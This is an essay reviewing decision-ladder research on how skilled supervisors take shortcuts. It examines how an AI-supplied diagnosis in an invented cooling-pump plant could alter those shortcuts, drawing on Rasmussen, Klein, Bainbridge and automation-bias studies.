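# How human supervisors' shortcuts change when AI supplies intermediate judgements

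## The stages of a supervisor's decision and the shortcuts through them

Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control roughly as the work people do in starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. The people who do this work, called supervisors or operators, are found in chemical and nuclear plants, on flight decks and ships, and at the monitors beside hospital patients. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, note that their decisions can have very serious consequences and that good decisions require taking in a lot of information quickly. For most of a shift, the automation controls the process. The supervisor sets it up, monitors it, diagnoses faults, and steps in if necessary.

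Skilled people rarely take every step between noticing a problem and acting on it. They use shortcuts, which are learned associations that let them skip from an early step to a late one. Shortcuts save time and usually work in the conditions where people learned them, but they can be dangerous elsewhere. Many supervisors now also receive a judgement from a machine partway through, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Whether their shortcuts stay safe then depends a good deal on which steps they skip.

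### The decision ladder

The standard description of these steps is the decision ladder, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed largely from recordings of power-station operators thinking aloud. *The human data processor as a system component* (Rasmussen, 1974) set it out step by step, and *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) gave the version that later writers adapt. Rasmussen began with the steps that a novice would have to take, and could then describe skilled people by which of those steps they leave out.

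*A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) explains that the boxes in the drawing are activities and the ovals are the states of knowledge that those activities produce. For example, comparing a set of readings is an activity, while "the pump has failed" is a state of knowledge from which the next activity starts. The left leg of the ladder covers analysis of the situation, the top covers options and goals, and the right leg covers planning and action. The rungs are listed below with Rasmussen's questions, lightly reworded, and mostly Naikar's labels.

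| Activity | Question | State of knowledge produced |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a need to act? | Alert |
| Observation | What's going on? | Set of observations |
| Identification | What lies behind it? | State of the system |
| Prediction of consequences | What's the effect? | Options |
| Evaluation against goals | Which goal to choose? | Chosen goal, and from it a target state |
| Choice of task and resources | Which change in operating conditions is appropriate? | Task |
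| Planning | How to do it? | Procedure |
| Execution | | (The action itself) |

### An invented example: cooling flow falls

In a hypothetical plant, a pump drives cooling water through a chemical reactor. It has an identical standby, and both pumps draw water through the same strainer, a coarse filter that catches debris. One night, while a novice is on duty, the cooling flow falls and an alarm sounds.

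The alarm is the activation. It alerts the operator, but he doesn't yet know what is happening. Rasmussen wrote that a "process feeling", which comes from relay clicks and the noise of chart recorders as well as from the instruments, can prompt an experienced operator to act before any alarm. He also thought that in an automated plant this feeling easily stops matching the state of the process, so operators there generally depend on the warning signal.

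Next the novice observes. He cannot read every instrument on the panel, so he has to choose which ones to check. He notes that the flow, the pump's outlet pressure and its motor current have dropped, but the inlet pressure is normal.

Next he has to identify what is causing the readings. Rasmussen listed several ways to do this. An operator can match the readings to a set he remembers, trace the disturbance through the layout of the plant, reason from cause to effect, or guess and then test the guess. The novice has no such memories, so he reasons. Normal inlet pressure suggests that water is reaching the pump. Low outlet pressure and low current suggest that the pump is no longer pushing it. He concludes that the pump has failed, though he doesn't know why. Rasmussen separated finding out what is wrong, which is urgent, from locating the faulty component, which can wait until the plant is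 stable.

Without cooling, the reactor will reach its temperature limit in perhaps ten minutes. The novice could restore the flow, cut the heat going in, or shut the reactor down and lose the batch. These options conflict because a fault affects output, the equipment and any other jobs in hand. To choose, he needs to judge what his employer expects of him on cost and risk. He decides to stay well under the temperature limit and to save the batch if he can. His target state is therefore normal flow with the reactor still running.

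Now he comes down the right leg. The standby pump is available and would bring the plant to the target state, so his task is to start it. He plans to check that the inlet valve is open, start the motor, open the outlet valve slowly, and then isolate the failed pump. He takes more care over any step he could not reverse. Then he carries out the plan. The climb and descent have taken four minutes.

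A veteran in the same chair glances at the panel, sees flow, outlet pressure and current down together, and starts the standby pump within fifteen seconds. She has skipped a good deal:

- identification: she did not ask whether anything other than a failed pump could produce those readings, and she never looked at the inlet pressure
- prediction: she did not work out how long the reactor can go without cooling
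- evaluation: she did not consider whether to keep the reactor running at all
- choice of task: she did not compare the standby pump with cutting the heat
- planning: the starting sequence came to her as a single practised routine.

She will nearly always be right, and she saves useful time. But suppose the strainer is blocked. Flow, outlet pressure and motor current drop in much the same way, and only the inlet pressure differs among the novice's four readings. The standby pump draws through the same strainer, so starting it does nothing for the reactor and uses up some of the ten minutes.

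Rasmussen distinguished information that characterises a state, which usually accompanies it, from information that defines the state, which is enough to tell it from the alternatives. The veteran's three readings characterise a pump failure, and adding the inlet pressure brings them much closer to defining one. Rasmussen wanted displays on which the patterns people learn to recognise would also be enough to define the state, because otherwise operators would make routine leaps in situations that were not routine.

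He also argued that shortcuts usually serve people well because, in a well-designed plant, more dangerous events should occur less often. The frequent events on which people build their shortcuts are therefore mostly low in risk, and the operator can often undo a mistake. Dangerous events tend to be coincidences of several faults that nobody has rehearsed. If he is right, operators have the least practice with the events in which an error does the most harm.

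### Shunts and leaps

The veteran's shortcut could have worked in either of two ways.

In a shunt, an activity leads directly to a later state of knowledge than the one it would normally produce. For example, the veteran looks at the panel and perceives a job to do, "standby pump", rather than a set of separate readings.

In a leap, a supervisor goes directly from one state of knowledge to another, with no activity between them. The veteran sees that three readings are down and, from that set of observations, thinks of the task. A colleague who worked out that the pump had failed and at once thought "start the standby" would also be leaping, but from the state of the system to the task.

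Rasmussen used "shunting" for both mechanisms, and his 1976 diagram leaves out the direct leaps between states. People who design cockpit aids now use the paired terms. Banks, Plant and Stanton (2020), in *Leaps and shunts*, apply the ladder to an engine oil leak to work out what help a pilot would need. Shortcuts can also run backwards. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* distinguishes left-to-right shortcuts, where a familiar situation triggers an action, from right-to-left ones, where an intended action sends the person back for more information. The veteran is going from right to left if, with her hand on the switch, she stops to check that the standby pump has power.

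An onlooker may not be able to tell a shunt from a leap. But a leap starts from something the veteran knows and could state, so a colleague could challenge it, whereas a shunt may leave nothing to challenge except the task itself.

According to Rasmussen, people begin a conscious activity only if they recognise some uncertainty in the state of knowledge they have just reached. Otherwise they either accept that state and stop, or leap to another one and skip the steps between. On this account, whether people check depends on how much doubt they feel, which may have little to do with the actual chance of error. The veteran facing the blocked strainer feels no doubt, so she doesn't look at the inlet pressure.

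The loss of US Airways Flight 1549 involved a leap whose conditions did not hold. Birds struck both engines at about 2,800 feet, and the crew quickly called for the checklist for a dual engine failure. That checklist was meant for a total loss of thrust above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for about a third of it. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* summarises the accident investigation, which found that they also lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were too damaged to restart. On the ladder this looks like a leap from a state of the system, "both engines have failed", to a procedure. It is hard to call the leap careless, since the pilots had no information from which to judge the extent of the damage. Everyone on board survived the ditching in the Hudson River.

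### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen also sorted behaviour by what controls it. Skill-based behaviour follows practised patterns without conscious steering. Rule-based behaviour follows stored rules of the form "if this, do that". Knowledge-based behaviour draws on reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, and *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) describes it as slow and deliberate.

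The flow meter in the invented plant illustrates all three kinds of behaviour. An operator who trims a valve to hold the needle steady is showing skill-based behaviour. If the needle drops below a red mark and she starts the standby pump, her behaviour is rule-based. If the needle stays low with both pumps running and she begins to wonder where the water is going, her behaviour is knowledge-based.

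Naikar places three kinds of behaviour on the ladder. Knowledge-based behaviour follows the outer frame, all the way up and back down. Rule-based behaviour takes the shortcuts across the middle. Skill-based behaviour goes directly from activation to execution at the foot. Rasmussen labelled that bottom link "release of preset response". In the extreme case he described, an operator expects a particular task so strongly that a signal sets it off without the operator looking at anything else.

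Writers classify experts' shortcuts differently. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* links them to skill-based behaviour, whereas Naikar calls them rule-based. Naikar's usage has a practical advantage, because people can usually state the rules they follow, and others can then examine those rules. Skills are much harder to describe. Rasmussen gave the example of a coded bicycle lock. If someone who has long opened the lock without trouble tries to remember the code, they may be unable to open it until they turn away and think about something else.

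This is not a scale of competence either, because novices and experts both reason from knowledge. Novices do it laboriously because they have no rules to apply. Experts do it when a situation is new to them, and the hard part may be noticing that it is new.

### What the ladder does not claim

People's thoughts need not follow the order of the rungs. Rasmussen called his sequence "very idealized" and warned that the activities may not be clearly separate in time and that people often jump backwards and forwards among them. For instance, an operator trying to identify a fault will keep returning to the panel for another reading.

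The arrows in the drawing suggest otherwise. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and other experts decide, objected with his colleagues that flow diagrams of mental operations "end up looking like spaghetti graphs". Naikar quotes the remark and concedes that the arrows are misleading, but answers that the ladder is a template of what must be done in a system, regardless of how it is done or whether a person or a machine does it. Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using the Decision-Ladder to Add a Formative Element to Naturalistic Decision-Making Research*, likewise treat the decision separately from the actor and the context. Rasmussen's own captions have a somewhat different emphasis, since they describe a sequence of mental activities. Reading the ladder as a template is more useful for a control room with computers in it, because either a person or a machine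 can then establish the state of the plant.

Suppose the invented plant acquires an AI that reads the same instruments and announces "pump failure" when the alarm sounds. The announcement is a supplied judgement, a state of knowledge that the supervisor receives from a machine without doing the observing and identifying that would normally produce it.

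## Field studies of skilled operators working from their own judgement

Knowing how skilled people reach a judgement when no machine offers one makes it easier to see what a supplied judgement changes. Researchers have mostly studied unaided judgement by asking people to talk while they work, or by interviewing them afterwards about a difficult incident. They found many shortcuts and little comparison of options. But people find it hard to report a step they did not take, which weakens both methods for studying shortcuts.

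### Power-station operators thinking aloud

Rasmussen recorded operators' running commentary while they started up thermal power stations. He suspected that operators mishandled rare emergencies by applying habits from ordinary days. He preferred real work to laboratory tasks because isolated experiments would not trigger those habits.

In most of the commentary, operators stated what they believed to be true, such as "boiler ready for start up". They seldom read out a number, and when they did, they were usually comparing it with a prescribed value. They hardly mentioned planning their tasks or their instrument readings, and they did not seem to weigh alternatives. They described their observations and reasoning in detail only when part of the job was unfamiliar. In the ladder's terms, they reported the states of knowledge but left out most of the activities between them.

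Rasmussen called this analysis tentative and gave no counts. He recognised that another possible explanation was that people find it difficult to keep talking for long periods, but he thought it more likely that practised operators were using mental processes they could not put into words. When unfamiliar tasks required reasoning, operators could evidently describe it, which gives his explanation some support.

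### Electronic troubleshooters

Operators' reasoning was easiest to hear when something had gone wrong, but faults at power stations were too rare to supply many recordings. Rasmussen therefore turned to technicians who repaired electronic equipment. He and a colleague, Jensen, analysed 40 of the technicians' think-aloud records in *Mental Procedures in Real Life Tasks* (1974).

Rasmussen reported that in normal workshop conditions the technicians rarely reasoned about how the particular device worked. They followed the usual route of a signal through the circuit, took a reading at a convenient point, judged it good or bad, and moved on to the next. This routine works on many kinds of equipment and needs only a rough idea of each. But the technicians did not consider what several readings implied together.

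When taking a reading was unpleasant or risky, the technicians thought more carefully about the information they already had and how the equipment worked. So they were capable of reasoning from knowledge, and their working conditions seem to have determined whether they did.

They also stuck to their familiar routines even when careful thought would have led them to the fault more quickly. Such shortcuts save mental effort but not always time. Rasmussen attributed the habit to "the law of least resistance", which suggests that a supervisor's willingness to think a problem through may depend on how easy it is to do something else.

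### Fire commanders and the recognition-primed decision model

Klein's research began with the officers who direct crews at the scene of a fire. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed highly proficient commanders about past incidents. They found evidence of commanders comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of decision points. Most often, commanders identified the situation as typical and knew a course of action that suited it.

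This surprised the researchers, who had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options. Commanders usually came up with only one. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, recount this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), their article about when to trust experts.

The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. According to Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, an experienced person holds a large stock of patterns and matches the situation to one of them. The pattern includes the cues that matter, what to expect next, which goals are plausible, and what people typically do. Naikar reproduces an example from Klein's work in which a truck with a ruptured fuel tank has overturned on a highway and is burning while a passer-by tries to rescue the driver. The commander expects an explosion.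 His goals are to complete the rescue, put out the fire and block the traffic, and he decides to help with the rescue and to call for police, foam and a rescue unit.

Before acting, the commander may run a mental simulation, imagining how the action would play out in this particular place. If it would work, he goes ahead. If it would nearly work, he adapts it, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. He takes the first workable option rather than looking for the best one. Because fires grow so fast, an adequate action now is often worth more than a better one later. Klein thought that pattern matching alone would be too risky, since it sometimes produces flawed options, and that full analysis would be too slow.

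Klein reports that recognition-primed strategies generally accounted for 80% to 90% of decisions in the interviews about challenging incidents, and that other researchers have replicated this. He considers it more critical to test the model's prediction that the first option an experienced person thinks of will usually be satisfactory. In a 1995 study of chess players, Klein and colleagues found that the first moves that came to mind were much better than chance. This evidence is useful because it concerns the quality of the moves and doesn't rely on the players' explanations of how they found them.

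The 12% figure depends on Klein's definition of a decision as any commitment to a course of action where plausible alternatives existed, even if the person never thought of them. Under that definition, many decision points will almost automatically involve no comparison. The team also chose commanders for their proficiency, so the interviews are good evidence of how successful commanders say they work, but they can't be used to estimate how often the same shortcuts fail.

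### The model on the ladder

Klein's model and Rasmussen's ladder both came from watching or questioning experts doing real work. Naikar asked whether the ladder could accommodate what Klein had found, and traced each of the three variations of his model on it.

| Variation | What the expert does | Path on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Simple match | Recognises a typical situation and takes the typical action | From observation directly to the state of the system, including a likely course of action, and then to execution |
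| Diagnosis | Notices that the information fits no typical case, fits several, or contradicts an expectation | Back to observation for more information, then the same shortcut once the situation is clear |
| Evaluation | Imagines the action, then carries it out, changes it or rejects it | The same shortcut, with a review of the tasks, resources or sequence before execution |

The veteran in the invented plant is making a simple match when she starts the standby pump. If she imagined the action first, she would probably picture the motor starting and the valve opening, and be satisfied, because her simulation would assume that the first pump had failed. It would test her plan but not her diagnosis, unless she happened to picture the blocked strainer.

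Her expectation that the flow will recover once the standby is running protects her better. When the flow doesn't recover, she has a reason to return to the panel, but by then she has already acted and lost time.

Naikar also set out where the two accounts differ. The ladder does not show how an expert recognises a situation, whether by matching its features to a remembered case, building a story to explain an anomaly, or running a mental simulation. Naikar says this is deliberate, because the ladder is a template of what a system must do, not how it does it. Klein's model is about people, chiefly experts in familiar situations, while the ladder also covers novices and experts in unfamiliar ones.

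A designer following Klein's model would offer aids that help people size up a situation and imagine how an action will unfold, while one following the ladder would support every stage, including slow reasoning when recognition fails. The two accounts conflict less than their diagrams suggest, because Klein accepted that people need analysis when a task is unfamiliar, when they have time, when they must justify or optimise a decision, or when they disagree about what is going on.

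### Eight pilots and an unfamiliar emergency

*Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* applied both accounts to a situation that hardly any of its participants had met. Researchers interviewed eight airline pilots by video for about an hour each, described a bird strike like that of Flight 1549, and asked what each pilot would do. The pilots averaged 7,085 flying hours, but their hours varied very widely.

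None of the eight pilots had lost both engines in flight. Two had done so in a simulator, but one of them had been cruising at 20,000 feet and thought that experience would not help just after take-off. But all eight trained regularly for losing one engine on take-off.

The closest pattern the pilots had came from that training, and it didn't fit the situation exactly. In the researchers' combined account, the pilots would decide that at least one engine was badly damaged, shut it down, and plan to return to the airport. They would realise only then that the remaining engine could not keep them in the air. Cockpit displays don't show which of the two engines is more damaged, so a pilot several steps into a sensible procedure might have shut down the less damaged one.

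When the researchers mapped the decision onto the ladder, they found no shortcuts from analysis to action, but they found two in the opposite direction, where pilots went back for fresh information. They attributed the missing shortcuts to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the event, despite their expertise in flying. This agrees with Rasmussen's records, in which operators reasoned in detail when they met something new.

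This is weak confirmation, though. The interviewers asked how pilots would assess the situation, what information they would use, and whether anticipated consequences would influence them, which invites people to describe a full climb up the ladder. The researchers warn that the answers were hypothetical, and that startle and time pressure can strongly affect real decisions. The pilots also said that they would rely on checklists, and the crew of Flight 1549 leapt to theirs. A pilot in a real cockpit might well take a shortcut that she would not mention in an interview.

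### What people can report about skipped steps

Rasmussen's 1974 report opens with a passage in which the French writer Xavier de Maistre burns his fingers on hot fire tongs while his mind is elsewhere. De Maistre remarks that people can easily think of other things while doing a mechanical task, but find it extremely difficult to watch themselves act.

Rasmussen explained this by proposing that people process information in two ways. Conscious processing is slow and takes one thing at a time, while the other kind is fast, handles many things at once, and runs mostly outside awareness. If so, a commentary can only include what reaches the conscious part. When asked in the discussion printed with his 1976 paper which mental processes this kind of analysis could get at, Rasmussen said he did not yet know.

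Another questioner asked whether talking interferes with the work. Rasmussen knew of no study that ruled it out. But after about 30 of the troubleshooting records, he had discussed the technicians' procedures and possible improvements with them, and he saw no significant change in later records. He concluded that it is hard to disturb a skilled person's routine, and that if talking gets in the way, the person stops talking. This gives some reassurance that talking doesn't change the routine, but it also makes the record harder to interpret, because a silence might mean that the operator skipped a step, took it without noticing, or was too busy to mention it.

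Interviews have a different problem. Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. They describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but they described a range of cues when researchers took them through particular incidents. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital.

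Careful questioning can therefore recover cues that people use but cannot name, and others can then check those cues. It is much less useful for proving that someone skipped a step. One fire commander might briefly consider a second option and forget it by the time of the interview, while another might unwittingly report a comparison he never made. A better way to establish that someone skipped a check is to arrange a case in which the check would have changed the answer, and see what the person does.

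### When a shortcut is safe

Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had long admired it. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities.

The first condition requires cues that are reliably linked to what the person is trying to judge. An environment can meet this condition even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a good deal of chance, but good moves still reliably improve a player's prospects. The second condition requires long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, since experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

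Chess meets both conditions. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn the patterns they rely on, which researchers have put at 50,000 to 100,000 for masters. Firefighting probably meets them too, because commanders soon see whether an action is working. Clinical psychology often doesn't. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, largely because the clinicians were inconsistent.

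People cannot tell from their own confidence which kind of environment they are in. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. If supervisors check only when they feel doubt, as Rasmussen thought, they may never check an unsafe shortcut.

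The conditions also have to hold for the particular judgement, not just for the job. A plant operator may have excellent intuitions about start-ups, which she has done hundreds of times, but no useful ones about a fault she has never seen. Automation can widen this gap if it leaves her with less practice.

### The faulty meter

Taylor and Rasmussen (1976), in *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction*, give an example in which an operator learns the wrong lesson from ample experience. A power-station operator is instructed to disconnect load to save the generator if the frequency meter reads below 58 cycles per second. If every such reading he has met came from a bad meter, he may "very reasonably" change the rule to "calibrate the meter". They say that a generator was lost in this way during the American blackout of 1965.

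The operator in this example had practice, and he may well have had prompt feedback too, if each calibration corrected the meter. But he had never experienced a frequency that was really low. A single low reading looks the same whether the meter is wrong or the frequency is really low, so nothing in his past could have taught him to tell them apart. The new rule was right nearly every time, but a generator was lost when it was wrong. Taylor and Rasmussen observe that operators who explain away an alarming reading as an instrument error are judging by probability and not by risk.

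The same pattern appeared in a butadiene explosion at a chemical plant in Texas City. A flow meter showed a continuous flow although the valve on that line was closed. The operator assumed that the meter was off calibration, partly because its trace was a straight line near the bottom of the chart. Flow through a closed valve can mean a leak, and in this case there was one, though Taylor and Rasmussen admit that this is easy to say afterwards. The closed valve and the flow reading were alarming only in combination, but Taylor and Rasmussen argue that skilled operators compare observations with their expectations one at a time, much as the troubleshooters judged each reading on its own.

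These accident reports show how the shortcut can destroy the evidence against it. At a nuclear reactor, workers had blocked some of the cooling tubes for a test and left a disk behind in one of them. During a later test, the pressure gauge for that tube clearly indicated a blockage, but the shift supervisor did not recognise it as a sign of trouble. An instrument mechanic adjusted the gauge until it gave a normal-looking mid-scale reading. The tube stayed blocked, and a fuel element melted. Because these are accident reports, they can't show how often operators dismiss a true reading or correctly dismiss a false one.

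## What theory says changes when a machine supplies one step

In the invented plant, the AI now announces "pump failure" when the cooling alarm sounds. Theorists considered messages of this kind long before machine learning reached control rooms. They mostly asked how people and machines should divide the decision ladder, and what people would need to know to do their share. Much of their work is argument rather than measurement, but they made fairly definite predictions about what should go right and wrong.

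### Three partners on one ladder

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe supervisory control as teamwork among the designer, the automatic system and the operators. The designer is absent but takes part through the decisions he built into the automatic system and the operators' training. He cannot foresee every disturbance, so he needs a competent representative on site, and they see an operator who deals with an unusual fault as completing the design.

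A person and a machine can work in parallel, each on a different goal. Some events develop too fast, or do too much harm, for the response to wait for a person. The designer decides in advance which measurements define such an event and what the machine should do when it occurs. In the invented plant, an automatic system could shut the reactor down at its temperature limit while the operator tries to save the batch. In principle, the operator and the system are on separate ladders and have almost nothing to communicate.

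Rasmussen and Goodstein doubted that this separation would last. Designers are seldom fully confident in automatic protection, so they tell operators to watch it and to intervene if it fails. The operator then takes part in the machine's decision, and she can't judge when to override the machine unless she knows why the designer built it that way.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, discuss a case where this went badly. MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. The designers expected pilots to handle any failure with an existing checklist procedure. But the instrument failures that triggered MCAS also set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already diagnosing several problems when it began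 to act. Their instruments did not show the sensor's signal. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching that signal would have seen it indicate a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb, and would have blamed the sensor.

The partners can also work in series, taking turns on one ladder and handing over a state of knowledge at each turn. In Rasmussen and Goodstein's example, operators diagnose a large break in a steam pipe, then look up the priorities and plan that the designer stored for that fault. Designers typically left diagnosis to the operators because symptoms vary so much. In the invented plant, the AI supplies the diagnosis and leaves the planning to the operator, which reverses these roles.

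### Stored answers and the assumptions behind them

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, some designers wanted to take over diagnosis as well. They proposed procedures with fixed rules that would lead operators from symptoms to the next step. Others proposed computer tables that would turn patterns of alarms into advice. Rasmussen and Goodstein warned that both approaches risked "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

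A stored diagnosis covers only events that somebody analysed beforehand. Operators tend to recognise these events already, so the diagnosis adds little. A rare combination of faults has no entry, and may match the entry for something more common. For example, a veteran operator can recognise a failed pump without a table, but a table that lists only failed pumps will mislead her when the fault is a blocked strainer.

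Part of the warning still applies to modern AI, even though it doesn't rely on a table that a designer filled in. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) says that deep learning finds statistical patterns in training data and can fail when conditions differ from those in the data. A plant might, for example, have hundreds of records of failing pumps and only two of blocked strainers. The article also describes newer, more general models as promising, since they perform well on some tasks that nobody trained them for.

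The warning therefore applies most strongly to a narrow system that sorts alarms into familiar categories. A system that analyses live data afresh is closer to what Rasmussen and Goodstein recommended. They wanted computers to run engineering analyses on current measurements, such as checking that sensor readings are consistent with one another and that mass and energy balance. Predictions stored in advance would only supplement these analyses. In the invented plant, a computer could compare the pressure rise across the pump with the pump's known characteristics, which might show that the pump itself was working properly.

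They also argued that operators need to know the assumptions behind a result as well as the result itself. Real events vary more than a designer's categories allow for, and maintenance and repair mistakes affect which equipment is available on a given day. Operators should therefore treat a stored instruction as recommended practice and adapt it, which they can do safely only if they know its preconditions.

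Suppose a diagnosis of "pump failure" rests on the assumption that the strainer is clean because a crew cleans it every week. The operator may know that the crew didn't come this week. If the message includes the assumption, she can see at once that it may not hold. Otherwise, she has to guess that the missed cleaning is relevant to the diagnosis.

Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that control room operators seldom receive such knowledge. Manuals explain how equipment behaves, but the reasons for design choices tend to survive only in company habits or the minutes of old project meetings, and the person who knew them has moved to another job. Even the developers of a learned model may be unable to state all its assumptions, although they can report which faults the training data contained.

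### The stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a simpler way to describe how work is divided between people and machines. A machine can do none, some or all of the work at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. For example, a modest aid to analysis in the invented plant would plot the inlet and outlet pressures side by side, while a stronger one would display the diagnosis "pump failure". The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work at each stage.

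Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing some of it. *Designing automation for human use* (2000) therefore uses the model to judge designs mainly by their effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The machine's reliability and the risks of a wrong action are secondary criteria.

Li's dissertation, *Exploring Automated Trading*, marks these four stages on Rasmussen's ladder, then adds a layer that shows which activities the person performs and which the machine performs. Li's examples are two kinds of financial trading with different degrees of automation. Applied to the invented plant, the method gives roughly the following division.

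| Stage | Activities on the ladder | Before the AI | With the AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Activation, observation | Alarm, then operator | Machine |
| Analysing information | Identification | Operator | Machine |
| Selecting a decision | Prediction, evaluation against goals | Operator | Operator |
| Carrying out the action | Choice of task, planning, execution | Operator | Operator |

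The borders between the categories are rough, since choosing to start the standby pump could also count as decision selection. But a designer can redraw the same ladder for when the machine is wrong. The operator then has to do the observation and identification herself, which she no longer does on an ordinary shift.

Li also designed trading displays from these models and tested them in two experiments with 24 people each. The displays did not help people detect faults at first, but they did after Li corrected flaws in the automation.

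*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) applies the stages to AI. In one arrangement, "AI-assisted full human control", the AI does much of the acquiring and analysing and possibly some of the deciding. The name somewhat overstates the human's control, because an operator may control every action and still depend on the AI for everything she knows about the plant.

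*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises standard models of automation, including this one, for assuming one person and one machine. Control rooms usually have several people, and a colleague who missed the AI's message might be the one who looks at the inlet pressure.

### The cooling pump with an AI diagnosis

Suppose the AI isn't connected to the inlet pressure gauge, so it diagnoses cooling alarms from flow, outlet pressure and motor current. It is right about nearly all of them, but when the strainer blocks, it wrongly reports "pump failure".

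Four things change for the people in the control room. This list comes from analysing the invented case, not from research findings, although published work supports parts of it.

The supervisor now starts further along the ladder, with a state of the system instead of an alert. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the same shift using a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The AI observes and orients, and the person becomes mainly a safety checkpoint, often with little or no awareness of the situation. In Rasmussen's account, people reason further only if they recognise some uncertainty, and an unqualified "pump failure" gives them no sign of any.

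This probably affects the novice more than the veteran. He used to check the inlet pressure because he had to work out what was wrong, but with the AI he can go straight to choosing a task. He is now nearly as fast as the veteran, but he has none of her experience and no longer does the reasoning that protected him.

The machine's message also becomes the cue for action. The veteran used to switch to the standby pump when she saw three low readings. After some months of correct diagnoses, she may switch when she sees the message, because each time the flow recovers she has another reason to do the same again. This is an inference from how people learn shortcuts in general, but if it is right, her shortcut is now only as safe as the AI's diagnosis. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition, she can learn when to doubt the AI only if its mistakes have recognisable signs and she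 hears about them promptly. If the AI is rarely wrong, she will have few chances to learn.

When a machine supplies a step, people no longer make the observations they once made in passing while doing it themselves. The veteran used to glance over the rest of the panel on the way to her three readings, and might have noticed that the inlet pressure had been sagging since midnight. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why such glances matter. Operators keep in their heads a running picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in quickly without it can act only on minimal information.

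Requiring operators to log readings may not help much because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. But she was writing mainly about machines that control a process, not ones that diagnose it. A supervisor who gets a diagnosis from an AI may still handle the controls, and would then stay more aware of what the process is doing.

Finally, supervisors get less practice using their own cues. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. Operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She reported a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could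 not be expected to have.

In the invented plant, the veteran would keep her old cues for a while, but a novice trained alongside the AI might never learn them. Managers might see no ill effects until the veterans retired. The loss of practice is therefore much harder to study than the other changes, because it won't show up in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

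### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that people with an imperfect aid miss problems it doesn't report (omission errors) and follow its wrong advice (commission errors). The veteran makes a commission error when she starts the standby pump for a blocked strainer.

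*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both the errors and the benefits. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, and some of the students had a computer aid. The aid failed to report six events and gave wrong advice about another six. The students who used it had been told that it could make mistakes and that their gauges were always right.

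| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the six events with wrong advice, the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid raised the total score but caused failures that rarely occurred without it. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm those failures do, which the total score doesn't show.

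The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Telling operators that a machine is fallible may therefore do little to make them check it.

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

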